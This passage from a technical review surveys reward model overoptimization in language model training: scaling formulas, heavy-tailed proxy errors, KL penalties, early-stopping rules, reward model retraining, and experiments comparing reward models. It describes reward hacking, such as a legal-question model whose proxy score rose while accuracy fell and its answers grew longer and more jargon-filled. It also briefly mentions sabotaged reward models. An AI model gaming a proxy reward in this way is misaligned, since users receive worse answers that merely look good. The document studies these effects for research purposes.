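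Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds for very small changes, because its slope at zero is infinite. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization pressure across the two methods. A KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. It acted much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

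Later work supports the general shape of the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, the policy has about 2pM known candidates.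 Even the best of these is, on average, only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) better than a typical response. A KL divergence of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), so the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the data limit, and more data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit from 4.2σ to 5.2σ.

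Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. The formula also doesn't explain why the gold score falls, because the theory assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and selecting for such a proxy never lowers the true reward on average. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, and Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies to future work.

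True reward can also fall while the reported KL divergence is still tiny. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's average proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, and the logged KL divergence never exceeded 0.008. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

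Some of the early drop may be noise, since the test has only 84 questions. The logged KL divergence of 0.007 is also probably an average per token. If it covered whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the true change in accuracy between the two checkpoints to about 8 points. But over a 300-token answer, 0.007 per token adds up to about 2, which is enough to allow a large change. A KL divergence is hard to interpret unless the developer reports whether it is per token or per response.

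### Errors with heavy tails

Random noise in the proxy does not by itself make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gain in true reward is then a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward, which is half when the two variances are equal. Stronger selection picks up more noise, but it also keeps raising the true reward.

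*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result is very different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t as t grows. A policy can then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

1. Take all the responses with a proxy reward above t, and raise their total probability to c/t. Since they score more than t on average, this adds at least about c to the average proxy reward.

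2. If their original probability was p, the KL divergence is about (c/t) · log((c/t)/p).

3. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t. The KL divergence therefore goes to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more.

Suppose the reference policy produces a response with proxy reward of at least t with probability 1/t³, and we want to raise the expected proxy reward by 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy must raise the probability of these responses from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 100,000, it must raise their probability to only one in ten thousand, and the KL divergence is 0.0024. Since the KL divergence needed for any fixed gain approaches zero as t grows, the penalized proxy reward has no upper limit, whatever the penalty weight β.

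If the true reward has a light tail, almost none of this proxy gain is a gain in true reward. A normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ can rise by at most σ√(2K) at a KL divergence of K. For a true reward with standard deviation 1, that limit is about 0.07 at a KL divergence of 0.0024. If the proxy is also normally distributed, the same limit applies to it, and gaining 10 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

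A KL penalty works well when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the proxy is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, the best penalized policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor cancels when we calculate the average true reward. The policy therefore has the same average true reward as if it had trained on V with the same β, and lowering β raises that average.

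The cancellation requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite. Kwa and colleagues state their theorem for all light-tailed errors, and their definition of light-tailed includes errors with an exponential tail. For those errors, the average is infinite when β is small enough, so the theorem needs a somewhat stricter condition.

The stronger the optimization, the more it matters whether the proxy's error is independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for unusually good or bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones, with errors that average zero. Very high proxy scores then come mostly from ordinary responses with large errors, so true reward levels off however hard one selects. They suspect that some dependence between error and true reward explains the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Length may be an example. If longer answers were better in the training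 data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked light-tailed on the whole, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model. The best text they found scored only about 2 points above average and was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered only a small part of all possible text, so it doesn't rule out higher scores.

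Developers can prevent unlimited gains by capping the reward. But if the true reward has a heavy tail, as trading profits do, a cap makes the policy ignore the largest gains and losses.

### Stopping before the turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why true reward rises and then falls. In the earlier picture of policies as points in a polytope and rewards as arrows, training moves the point roughly in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. If the point starts inside the polytope and the proxy and true reward arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, true reward rises too. When the point reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower true reward.

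This happens in the earlier example with actions a, b and c, where the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.9 and the proxy rewards are 0.9, 0 and 1. A policy that starts by choosing at random earns 0.633 of true reward. Moving along the proxy's arrow makes a and c more likely and b less likely, until b's probability reaches zero. The policy then chooses action a 47% of the time and action c 53% of the time, and earns 0.947 of true reward. After that, it can only gain more proxy reward by replacing a with c, which lowers the true reward until it reaches 0.9, when the policy always chooses c.

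A developer who knows that the two arrows are at most θ apart can tell when to stop. A move at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow could be at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward's arrow. If that is more than 90 degrees, the move could lower the true reward. This is the case when cos φ is less than sin θ. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is the length of the proxy's arrow times cos φ, so the rule is to stop when this gain falls below

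sin θ · (length of the proxy's arrow)

where the length counts only the part of the arrow that lies in the polytope's plane. In the example, θ is 10.4 degrees and the length is 0.779, so the threshold is 0.141. The gain per unit of distance is 0.779 before the turn and 0.071 after it, so the policy stops at the turn with a true reward of 0.947.

The gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, so once it falls below the threshold, it stays below. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for a given path, stopping when the gain first falls below the threshold gives the best worst-case result over all true rewards of a fixed size within θ of the proxy.

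The rule also works in the earlier example of 10,000 responses, half of them bad, where a fully trained policy always gives the one bad response that the proxy overrates. If training starts from a uniform policy, the rule stops it when the policy no longer gives the other bad responses, and the policy earns a true reward of 0.9998.

However, training also stops when continuing would have helped. If the proxy in the three-action example were exactly right but the developer knew only that the angle was at most 10.4 degrees, training would stop with the policy at 0.953 instead of continuing to 1.

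Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grids, trees and random environments. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. A developer who doesn't know which proxies are harmful has to accept this loss on the harmless ones too.

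For a language model, the rule would require a bound on the angle over all possible responses, which nobody can measure directly. If the bound is too low, the rule may not prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues' robust method keeps optimizing instead of stopping, but it requires a similar guess about the correlation between the rewards.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

A developer can also update the reward model to suit the responses that the policy now gives, instead of stopping. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this without new labels by reusing the original comparisons and giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. Each comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' density ratios. A reward model with limited capacity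 can't fit every response well, so the weighting favors accuracy on the responses that the current policy is likely to give.

With unlimited data, this weighting gives the best reward model of its kind for the current policy, whereas the original reward model remains the best for the starting policy. With limited data, the error bound is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. If the policy has made some responses 100 times as likely, a weight can reach 10,000, and keeping the same bound would take 100 million times as many comparisons.

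Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. They also retrain only once every 100,000 training samples, and each time they make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response from the dataset.

| Task and model | Original reward model throughout | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
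|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The improvement is large for summaries and small for the chatbot. Only the first row is an average over several runs. Ackermann and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model to label the data and judge the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after they retrained twice.

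It is less clear that the corrected reward model caused the improvement. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the reference for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after retraining once and 71.7% after retraining twice. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further in stages. Lowering β alone didn't match the full method.

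The flattening may explain why the correction added so little. Raising the weights to the power 0.001 means that a comparison that has become a billion times less likely keeps 98% of its weight, so the retrained reward model learns from almost the same data as before. Weaker flattening did no better in their tests.

Reweighting also can't correct an error that the labels never revealed. If nobody compared the overrated response with another one, there is nothing to give more weight to. New labels on the current policy's responses can reveal such errors, and Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training proceeds in k rounds, each with a new reward model, and suppose α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds. The gain in gold score is then

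d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak gain is k times as large as with a single reward model, because each round can continue to its own peak. Gao and colleagues expect this not to hold when k is large and each round covers only a short distance, but they did not test it.

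## Do the guarantees survive neural networks and gradient training?

Most of the theorems so far compare the best possible policies for two rewards. A neural network can't represent every policy, and gradient training usually stops before it reaches the best one the network can represent. The limits on lost reward mostly still hold under these conditions, but the limits on behavioral divergence mostly don't. Gradient training has a different limit on divergence, which depends on how long training lasts.

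### Policies that fall short of the best

The three-step argument still works if we consider only the policies the network can represent, because the first step applies to every policy. Among these policies, the best one for the proxy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) compared with the best one for the true reward. If a policy outside this set would do even better on the true reward, that further loss comes from the network rather than the proxy.

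The STARC bound that Skalse and colleagues prove applies unchanged to neural networks and gradient training, because it covers any two policies that the proxy ranks, including the policies before and after training.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC theorem and its density ratio K cover only the two rewards' optimal policies. A half-trained robot may knock over a vase that neither optimal policy would touch, and K does not account for such transitions. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to half-trained policies.

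The smoothness bounds for a KL penalty are more fragile, because they rely on an exact solution that the network may be unable to represent. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each of which is A or B, and the reference policy gives all four combinations equally often. The reward is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The best penalized policy gives AA and BB about half the time each. But if the policy has to choose the second token without seeing the first, it can't mix AA and BB without also producing AB and BA. The best policy with this restriction produces either AA or BB 99.99% of the time.

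A bonus of 0.001 for AA or for BB is enough to determine which response the policy settles on. The two resulting rewards differ by at most 0.001, but the restriction raises the total variation distance between their best penalized policies from 0.005 to 0.9999. Settling on the wrong response loses only 0.001, which is within the linear bound of 2ε but 200 times the quadratic bound of ε²/(2β).

The example only requires two policies that the network can represent and a mixture of them that it can't. This is common with neural networks, even though real language models do condition on their earlier tokens.

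### When the model can't represent the answer

The network that represents the reward has limits too. Hong and colleagues, in work from June 2026, study a learner that has to pick from a fixed class of reward functions, which may not include the true one. To define the misspecification ζ, take each function's largest error over all prompts and responses, and then the smallest of these across the class. In each round, the learner fits a reward to past data, adds a bonus where the data are scarce, and follows the best penalized policy for the result. After n rounds, its total loss in the penalized objective is at most a constant times

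(C + nζ²)/β

where C reflects the complexity of the class and grows slowly with n for simple classes. Averaged over the rounds, the second term is the ζ²/β mentioned earlier, which more data doesn't reduce. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both ζ and β are 0.1, this is 0.1. If β is 0.01, it is 1, the whole range of the reward.

For tasks with H steps, the corresponding term is H³ζ²/β per run. With 100 steps, ζ = 0.01 and β = 1, it equals 100, the largest possible return. The definition of ζ is also stricter for these tasks, because at each step the class has to represent the reward plus the value of what comes next. A class that contains the exact reward can therefore still have a large ζ.

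These results restrict the reward functions the learner can consider but not the policies it can use. Hong and colleagues allow any policy and compute the best one exactly. They also assume that the learner is given ζ, though they describe a way to try several values when it isn't.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) restricts the policy as well. It compares the usual two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the policy's implied reward and adjusts the policy until this reward fits those comparisons.

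With unlimited data and perfect optimization, whether the two-stage method or DPO does better depends on which model is too limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best penalized policy, the two-stage method still finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO may not, because limiting the policy also limits the reward it implies. Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses doesn't always fix this. If the reward model is too limited but the policy network is not, DPO finds the best policy and the two-stage method may miss it. If both are too limited, either method can produce the better policy.

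Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually harder to represent than the reward. In mathematics, for example, a reward model only has to recognize a correct solution, but the best policy has to encode, at every token, how likely each continuation is to end in one. That probability depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

Their experiments are small but agree with the theory. They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. The two-stage method did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but worse when they instead froze most of the reward model.

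### Errors on rare responses

None of these results describe how training reaches a policy. Most language model training uses policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this process for softmax policies. A softmax policy computes a number for each response, called a logit, and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. In the paper's model, the logit is the dot product of the response's fixed feature vector and the trainable parameters. The analysis assumes one prompt, no KL penalty, and no sampling noise.

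If the feature vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a response's logit changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

The second factor is the response's advantage. Because of the first factor, a response the policy rarely gives has little influence on training, however wrong its score is.

Shang and colleagues turn this into a limit on behavioral divergence. Suppose two rewards differ only on a set of responses, by at most Δ, and train one policy on each from the same starting point. To keep the total variation distance between the policies below τ until time T, it is enough that the starting policy's total probability on that set is at most

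2τ / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. Time here is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The proof shows that a set with low probability stays improbable for a while under either reward. During that time, the two gradients are almost the same, and their small differences take time to build up. The exponential accounts for how fast those differences might build up.

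For τ = 0.01 and B = Δ = 1, the set's starting probability must be below about 9 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1 and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at T = 2. Very little learning happens in that time. Suppose there are two responses with orthogonal features and rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy starts by giving each half the time. It gives the better one 62% of the time at T = 1 and 72% at T = 2. It reaches 95% at about T = 12.4, when the condition requires a starting probability below 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

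A single long response can be improbable enough to meet even that condition. If a response has 300 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. But reward models tend to overrate whole categories of responses, such as flattering or overlong ones, and few people would worry about a category that rare.

Errors on rare responses can also stay harmless for much longer than the theorem guarantees. Suppose the proxy overrates the earlier response with probability 0.0001 by 1 instead of 10, and the other responses are all worth 0 and individually rare. The condition fails even at T = 1. But if the features are at right angles, the total variation distance is only about one in a million at T = 100, and the policy doesn't give the overrated response half the time until about T = 10,000. The best policy for this proxy always gives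 that response, so theorems about optimal policies can't show that early stopping protects against the error here.

A neural network weakens the protection because raising the logit of one response also raises the logits of responses with similar features. Flattering answers can become common without the policy sampling them first if they resemble good answers it already gives often.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

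Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by what they do to the growth of true reward during training.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can end with the policy giving the bad response |
| A bad response gets a middling score and starts out likelier than the best one | Harmful | Training can stall on the bad response |
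| A response gets a wrong score that is below the starting average | Usually benign | The response loses probability whatever its exact score |
| A response gets a wrong score but starts out very unlikely | Benign | The response hardly affects the gradient |
| A mediocre response gets a low score and starts out likelier than the best one | Can be beneficial | Training no longer stalls on the mediocre response |

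The third row has an exception, since scoring the best response below average is harmful. Whether an error is harmful also depends on the starting policy, so the same error can be benign for one language model and harmful for another. Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC don't account for the starting policy.

Shang and colleagues (last row) prove a surprising result: training on the true reward can stall on a mediocre response for arbitrarily longer than training on a proxy that wrongly scores that response lowest.

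Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the values used in their simulations, and the starting policy gives the best response 0.1% of the time, the mediocre one 93.9% and the bad one 6%. The average reward is 0.69, so the best response has an advantage of 0.31 and the mediocre one 0.11. But the logit of the mediocre response grows about 330 times as fast, because the policy gives it so much more often. The best response therefore becomes rarer at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly every time, that response has almost no advantage and the best response has almost no probability, so the gradient almost vanishes.

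With features at right angles, the policy needs more than 400,000 units of time to reach a 50% probability of giving the best response. If the proxy instead wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy needs fewer than 300. The guaranteed difference is much smaller. If p is the best response's starting probability, Shang and colleagues prove that the time grows at least as fast as 1/p^(14/13) with the accurate score and at most as fast as 1/p with the wrong one. This gap still grows without bound as p approaches zero.

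The stall also depends on how similar the responses are. If the feature vectors of the best and mediocre responses point in opposing directions, the stall lasts longer, and the policy may never reach the best response. If they point in similar directions, progress on the mediocre response also raises the best one, and there may be no stall. If they are extremely similar, the policy may need the mediocre response to have a decent score to reach the best one. Rewarding a rough draft of the right solution is therefore less likely to stall the policy than giving partial credit to a different approach.

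Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In those cases, the model could learn both if it got credit only for following both. But they found a case where half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so starting probabilities don't fully determine which reward is better. They also used the same theory to adjust ranking accuracy, and tested the adjusted measure on 13 reward models.

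### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Training can also be slow from the start. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score under the current policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

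Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times as long. The result limits how fast both proxy and true reward can grow, and it applies to neural networks that generate text one token at a time, not just to policies with fixed features. For softmax policies, low variance means a small gradient. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

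A proxy can rank responses accurately and still have low variance, because ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0.01 and 0. The proxy ranks every pair correctly. But if the policy gives A 0.1% of the time and splits the rest almost evenly between B and C, the variance is 0.063 under the true reward and 0.001 under the proxy. The minimum time is about four times as long with the proxy.

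Razin and colleagues prove that this difference has no upper bound. If every response has its own adjustable logit, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to a single good response. This result applies to early training, and accuracy matters more as training continues.

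One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model as the true reward. Squeezing that model's scores closer together without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate proxy. With all rewards on a common scale, the variance was 0.111 for this proxy and between 0.314 and 0.630 for five learned reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. True reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate proxy than with the learned models. In the first couple of epochs, it rose more slowly even when training on the true reward than when training on one of the learned models. With longer training, true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and could start to fall.

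In the earlier three-response example, training stalls under the true reward even though the variance starts at 0.18. The variance starts at only 0.004 under the proxy that scores the mediocre response at −1, yet training on that proxy is much faster. Shang and colleagues point out that the variance under the true reward collapses later, when the policy concentrates on the mediocre response. A developer who chose the reward with the higher starting variance would therefore pick the slower one.

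### Equivalent rewards, different policies

Razin and colleagues' accurate proxy ranks responses correctly but misranks some policies. In the example with A, B and C, always giving B has a true return of 0.5 and a mix of 10% A and 90% C has a true return of 0.1, but the proxy gives the mix a higher return. Its STARC distance from the true reward would therefore be greater than zero. Rewards that rank all policies identically have a STARC distance of zero, but they can still produce different policies after the same amount of training time.

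Rewards at distance zero from each other differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. The expected return under one is therefore a positive constant c times the expected return under the other, plus another constant. With exact gradients, the added constant has no effect and c only changes the speed of training, so both rewards take the policy along the same path. But if training stops at a fixed time, the policies are at different points on that path. In the example of two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the policy gives the better response 62% of the time at T = 1. Multiplying the rewards by 100 raises this to 99.5%, so the total variation distance between the two policies is 0.37 even though the distance between the rewards is zero.

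Developers often rescale rewards before training. Rescaling separately for each prompt removes this difference, but rescaling across all prompts at once can create a new one. Suppose one reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt. A second model gives the same scores plus a constant for each prompt, and these constants have a standard deviation of 10 across prompts. The two models are equivalent, but dividing each model's scores by their overall standard deviation makes the second model's differences between responses to the same prompt about 10 times smaller than the first's, and training with exact gradients about 10 times slower.

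Shaping and redistribution also matter when developers estimate gradients from samples, as they do in practice. For the simplest policy gradient method, shaping leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged but alters its noise, because it subtracts each state's potential from the return that follows. A potential close to each state's true value removes much of the noise, while a large random potential adds more. Redistribution can also add noise. If the two rooms behind the button give 5 and −3 instead of 1 and 1, estimating the button's value takes more samples.

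## Do similar reward models train similar language models?

Similar reward models often train language models that get similar scores, but so do reward models of very different quality. Occasionally, two reward models with the same accuracy have opposite effects. It is harder to tell whether the trained models behave alike, because most experiments report average scores and don't compare responses.

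### Unequal reward models, equal results

In most of RewardBench 2, the benchmark on which Puri and Prakash's sabotaged reward models did well, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores about 25. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that the benchmark score predicts best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses that the reward model picked out of 16.

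The benchmark predicts training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common policy gradient method, with a KL penalty (β = 0.05). Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The best-of-16 column below uses a different set of benchmarks, so its numbers are comparable only with each other.

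| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO | Average with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that match the language model | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| 3 trained on flipped preferences | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| 3 built on a different model | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

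The nine matching reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the language models trained on them differed by about one point. The best result, 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models. The one that scored 6.1 had learned nearly the opposite of the right preferences, and training on it lowered the language model's average by 16 points.

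The results probably look more alike than they would in ordinary use. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found across several training settings. If performance peaks early and then declines, the reported score is the peak, but a developer without the right benchmarks wouldn't know when to stop training. Two language models with an average score of 60 can also have different strengths, or get the same questions right in very different ways.

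### When the reward model and the policy don't match

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave some of the worst results in training. Malik and colleagues built them on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. They were the best of all 17 at picking one response out of 16, but training on them raised the language model's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the matching reward models. Lowering β to 0.0325 didn't close the gap.

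We would expect this from the theorems on density ratios. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, whereas PPO can increase a response's probability much more, including for responses on which the reward model may be unreliable. But the theorems don't explain why a Llama-based reward model should be less reliable on those responses than a Tulu-based one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B even come from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training.

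One possible reason is that reward models favor text from their own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and the same was true of the other two families. The preference was small but persisted when the reward models had the same training data. Nobody has shown that it causes the poor training results.

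Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model with the highest score. Their evidence comes from one language model and three mismatched reward models. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with each of 13 reward models, and the largest gain came from one built on Llama 3.2, ahead of four built on Qwen. They used a lower learning rate than Malik and colleagues and measured success with another reward model instead of benchmarks, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, Shang and colleagues' result suggests that a shared base model isn't always necessary.

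### Thirteen reward models and a corrected accuracy

Shang and colleagues studied whether developers can use ranking accuracy to choose which reward model to train on. They trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used RLOO, another policy gradient method, with β at 0.01 and about 10,000 prompts. In place of the true reward, they used ArmoRM, a reward model that was not among the 13.

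They also tested harm-aware accuracy, a version of ranking accuracy that reflects their finding that some errors are benign. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the worse response in a pair gets the higher score. The harm-aware version counts it only if the worse response also scores above the language model's own average for that prompt, which they estimate from ten samples. Suppose that average is 2, and the reward model gives the better response 0.5 and the worse one 1. The order is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training tends to make both responses rarer and the error hardly matters. If the worse response had scored 3, training would have made it more common, and the error would count.

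The correction can also miss a harmful error. If the reward model scores the best available response below average, harm-aware accuracy does not count the mistake as long as the worse response also scores below average.

The first two columns of results below show rank correlations, calculated from the published averages, between accuracy and the gain in true reward. The last two columns show the gains, with the reward model InternLM2-1.8B-Reward listed separately.

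| Language model | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Gain with the other 12 reward models | Gain with InternLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.46 | −1.95 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.01 to 2.26 | −0.97 |

The correction helps for the two Llama models and makes almost no difference for the others. For Qwen, the two kinds of accuracy are nearly identical. Qwen3 1.7B Base had no instruction training, so its own responses probably score low, and few responses in the comparison data score lower. That leaves almost no errors for the correction to discount.

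With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and all of these are much weaker. The improvement from the correction could be luck, although Shang and colleagues saw similar trends with a second dataset and a second stand-in for the true reward. Giving more weight to pairs of responses that the language model was likely to produce didn't consistently help. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts instead of the training prompts, the correlations were lower still and mostly negative.

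Accuracy predicted the gains poorly partly because they often differed so little. For Qwen, ten of the 13 reward models gave gains between 2.18 and 2.26, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. This doesn't explain the OLMo results, where the gains differed by more than the noise and the most accurate reward models tended to give smaller gains.

InternLM2 is a more serious problem for anyone choosing a reward model by accuracy. It ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, slightly above the median of the 13 reward models. It gave OLMo the largest gain of any of them but made Llama 3.2 1B much worse. When a GPT model compared responses from before and after training, it chose the trained OLMo's 63% of the time and the trained Llama 3.2 1B's less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B was 85.0% with both InternLM2 and a Skywork reward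 model that gave a gain of 0.39. The two reward models also ranked about the same share of pairs correctly.

The theorems allow for this. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, so it may not show that a reward model badly overrates one kind of response. If Llama sometimes gives such responses and OLMo almost never does, training with the same reward model can ruin Llama and improve OLMo. Shang and colleagues don't report what the ruined models wrote, so this explanation is a guess.

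### Same accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) ran one of the few experiments that compare the chosen responses directly. In *Helping or Herding?*, they pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models are small and old by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, but the design is unusually clean.

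The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these reward models picked the best of the same 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 26% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed, and 43% of the time if only their fine-tuning seeds differed. Chance agreement would be under 2%. With 16 responses to choose from, the figures were 40% and 57% for summaries, and 44% and 55% for a chatbot. Larger reward models did not agree more often than small ones.

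If two reward models pick different summaries from the same 64 samples 74% of the time, the total variation distance between their best-of-64 policies is at most 0.74 on average. The true distance may be much smaller, because when many summaries are about equally good, the reward models can disagree on nearly every batch and still favor the same kinds of summary over many batches.

We can also measure how much reward is lost when the two models disagree. Under one reward model, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The summary that model chose out of 64 scored 2.88, and the one chosen by a reward model with a different pretraining seed scored 2.35. So if the first reward model captures what we want and we select with the second, we lose 0.53 of a possible gain of 2.21, or 24%. For the chatbot, with 32 responses, the loss was 19%. The two reward models usually chose different responses,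 but selecting with the second still achieved most of the possible improvement. Real reward models can therefore have high behavioral divergence and fairly low regret, much as in the example of two equally correct answers.

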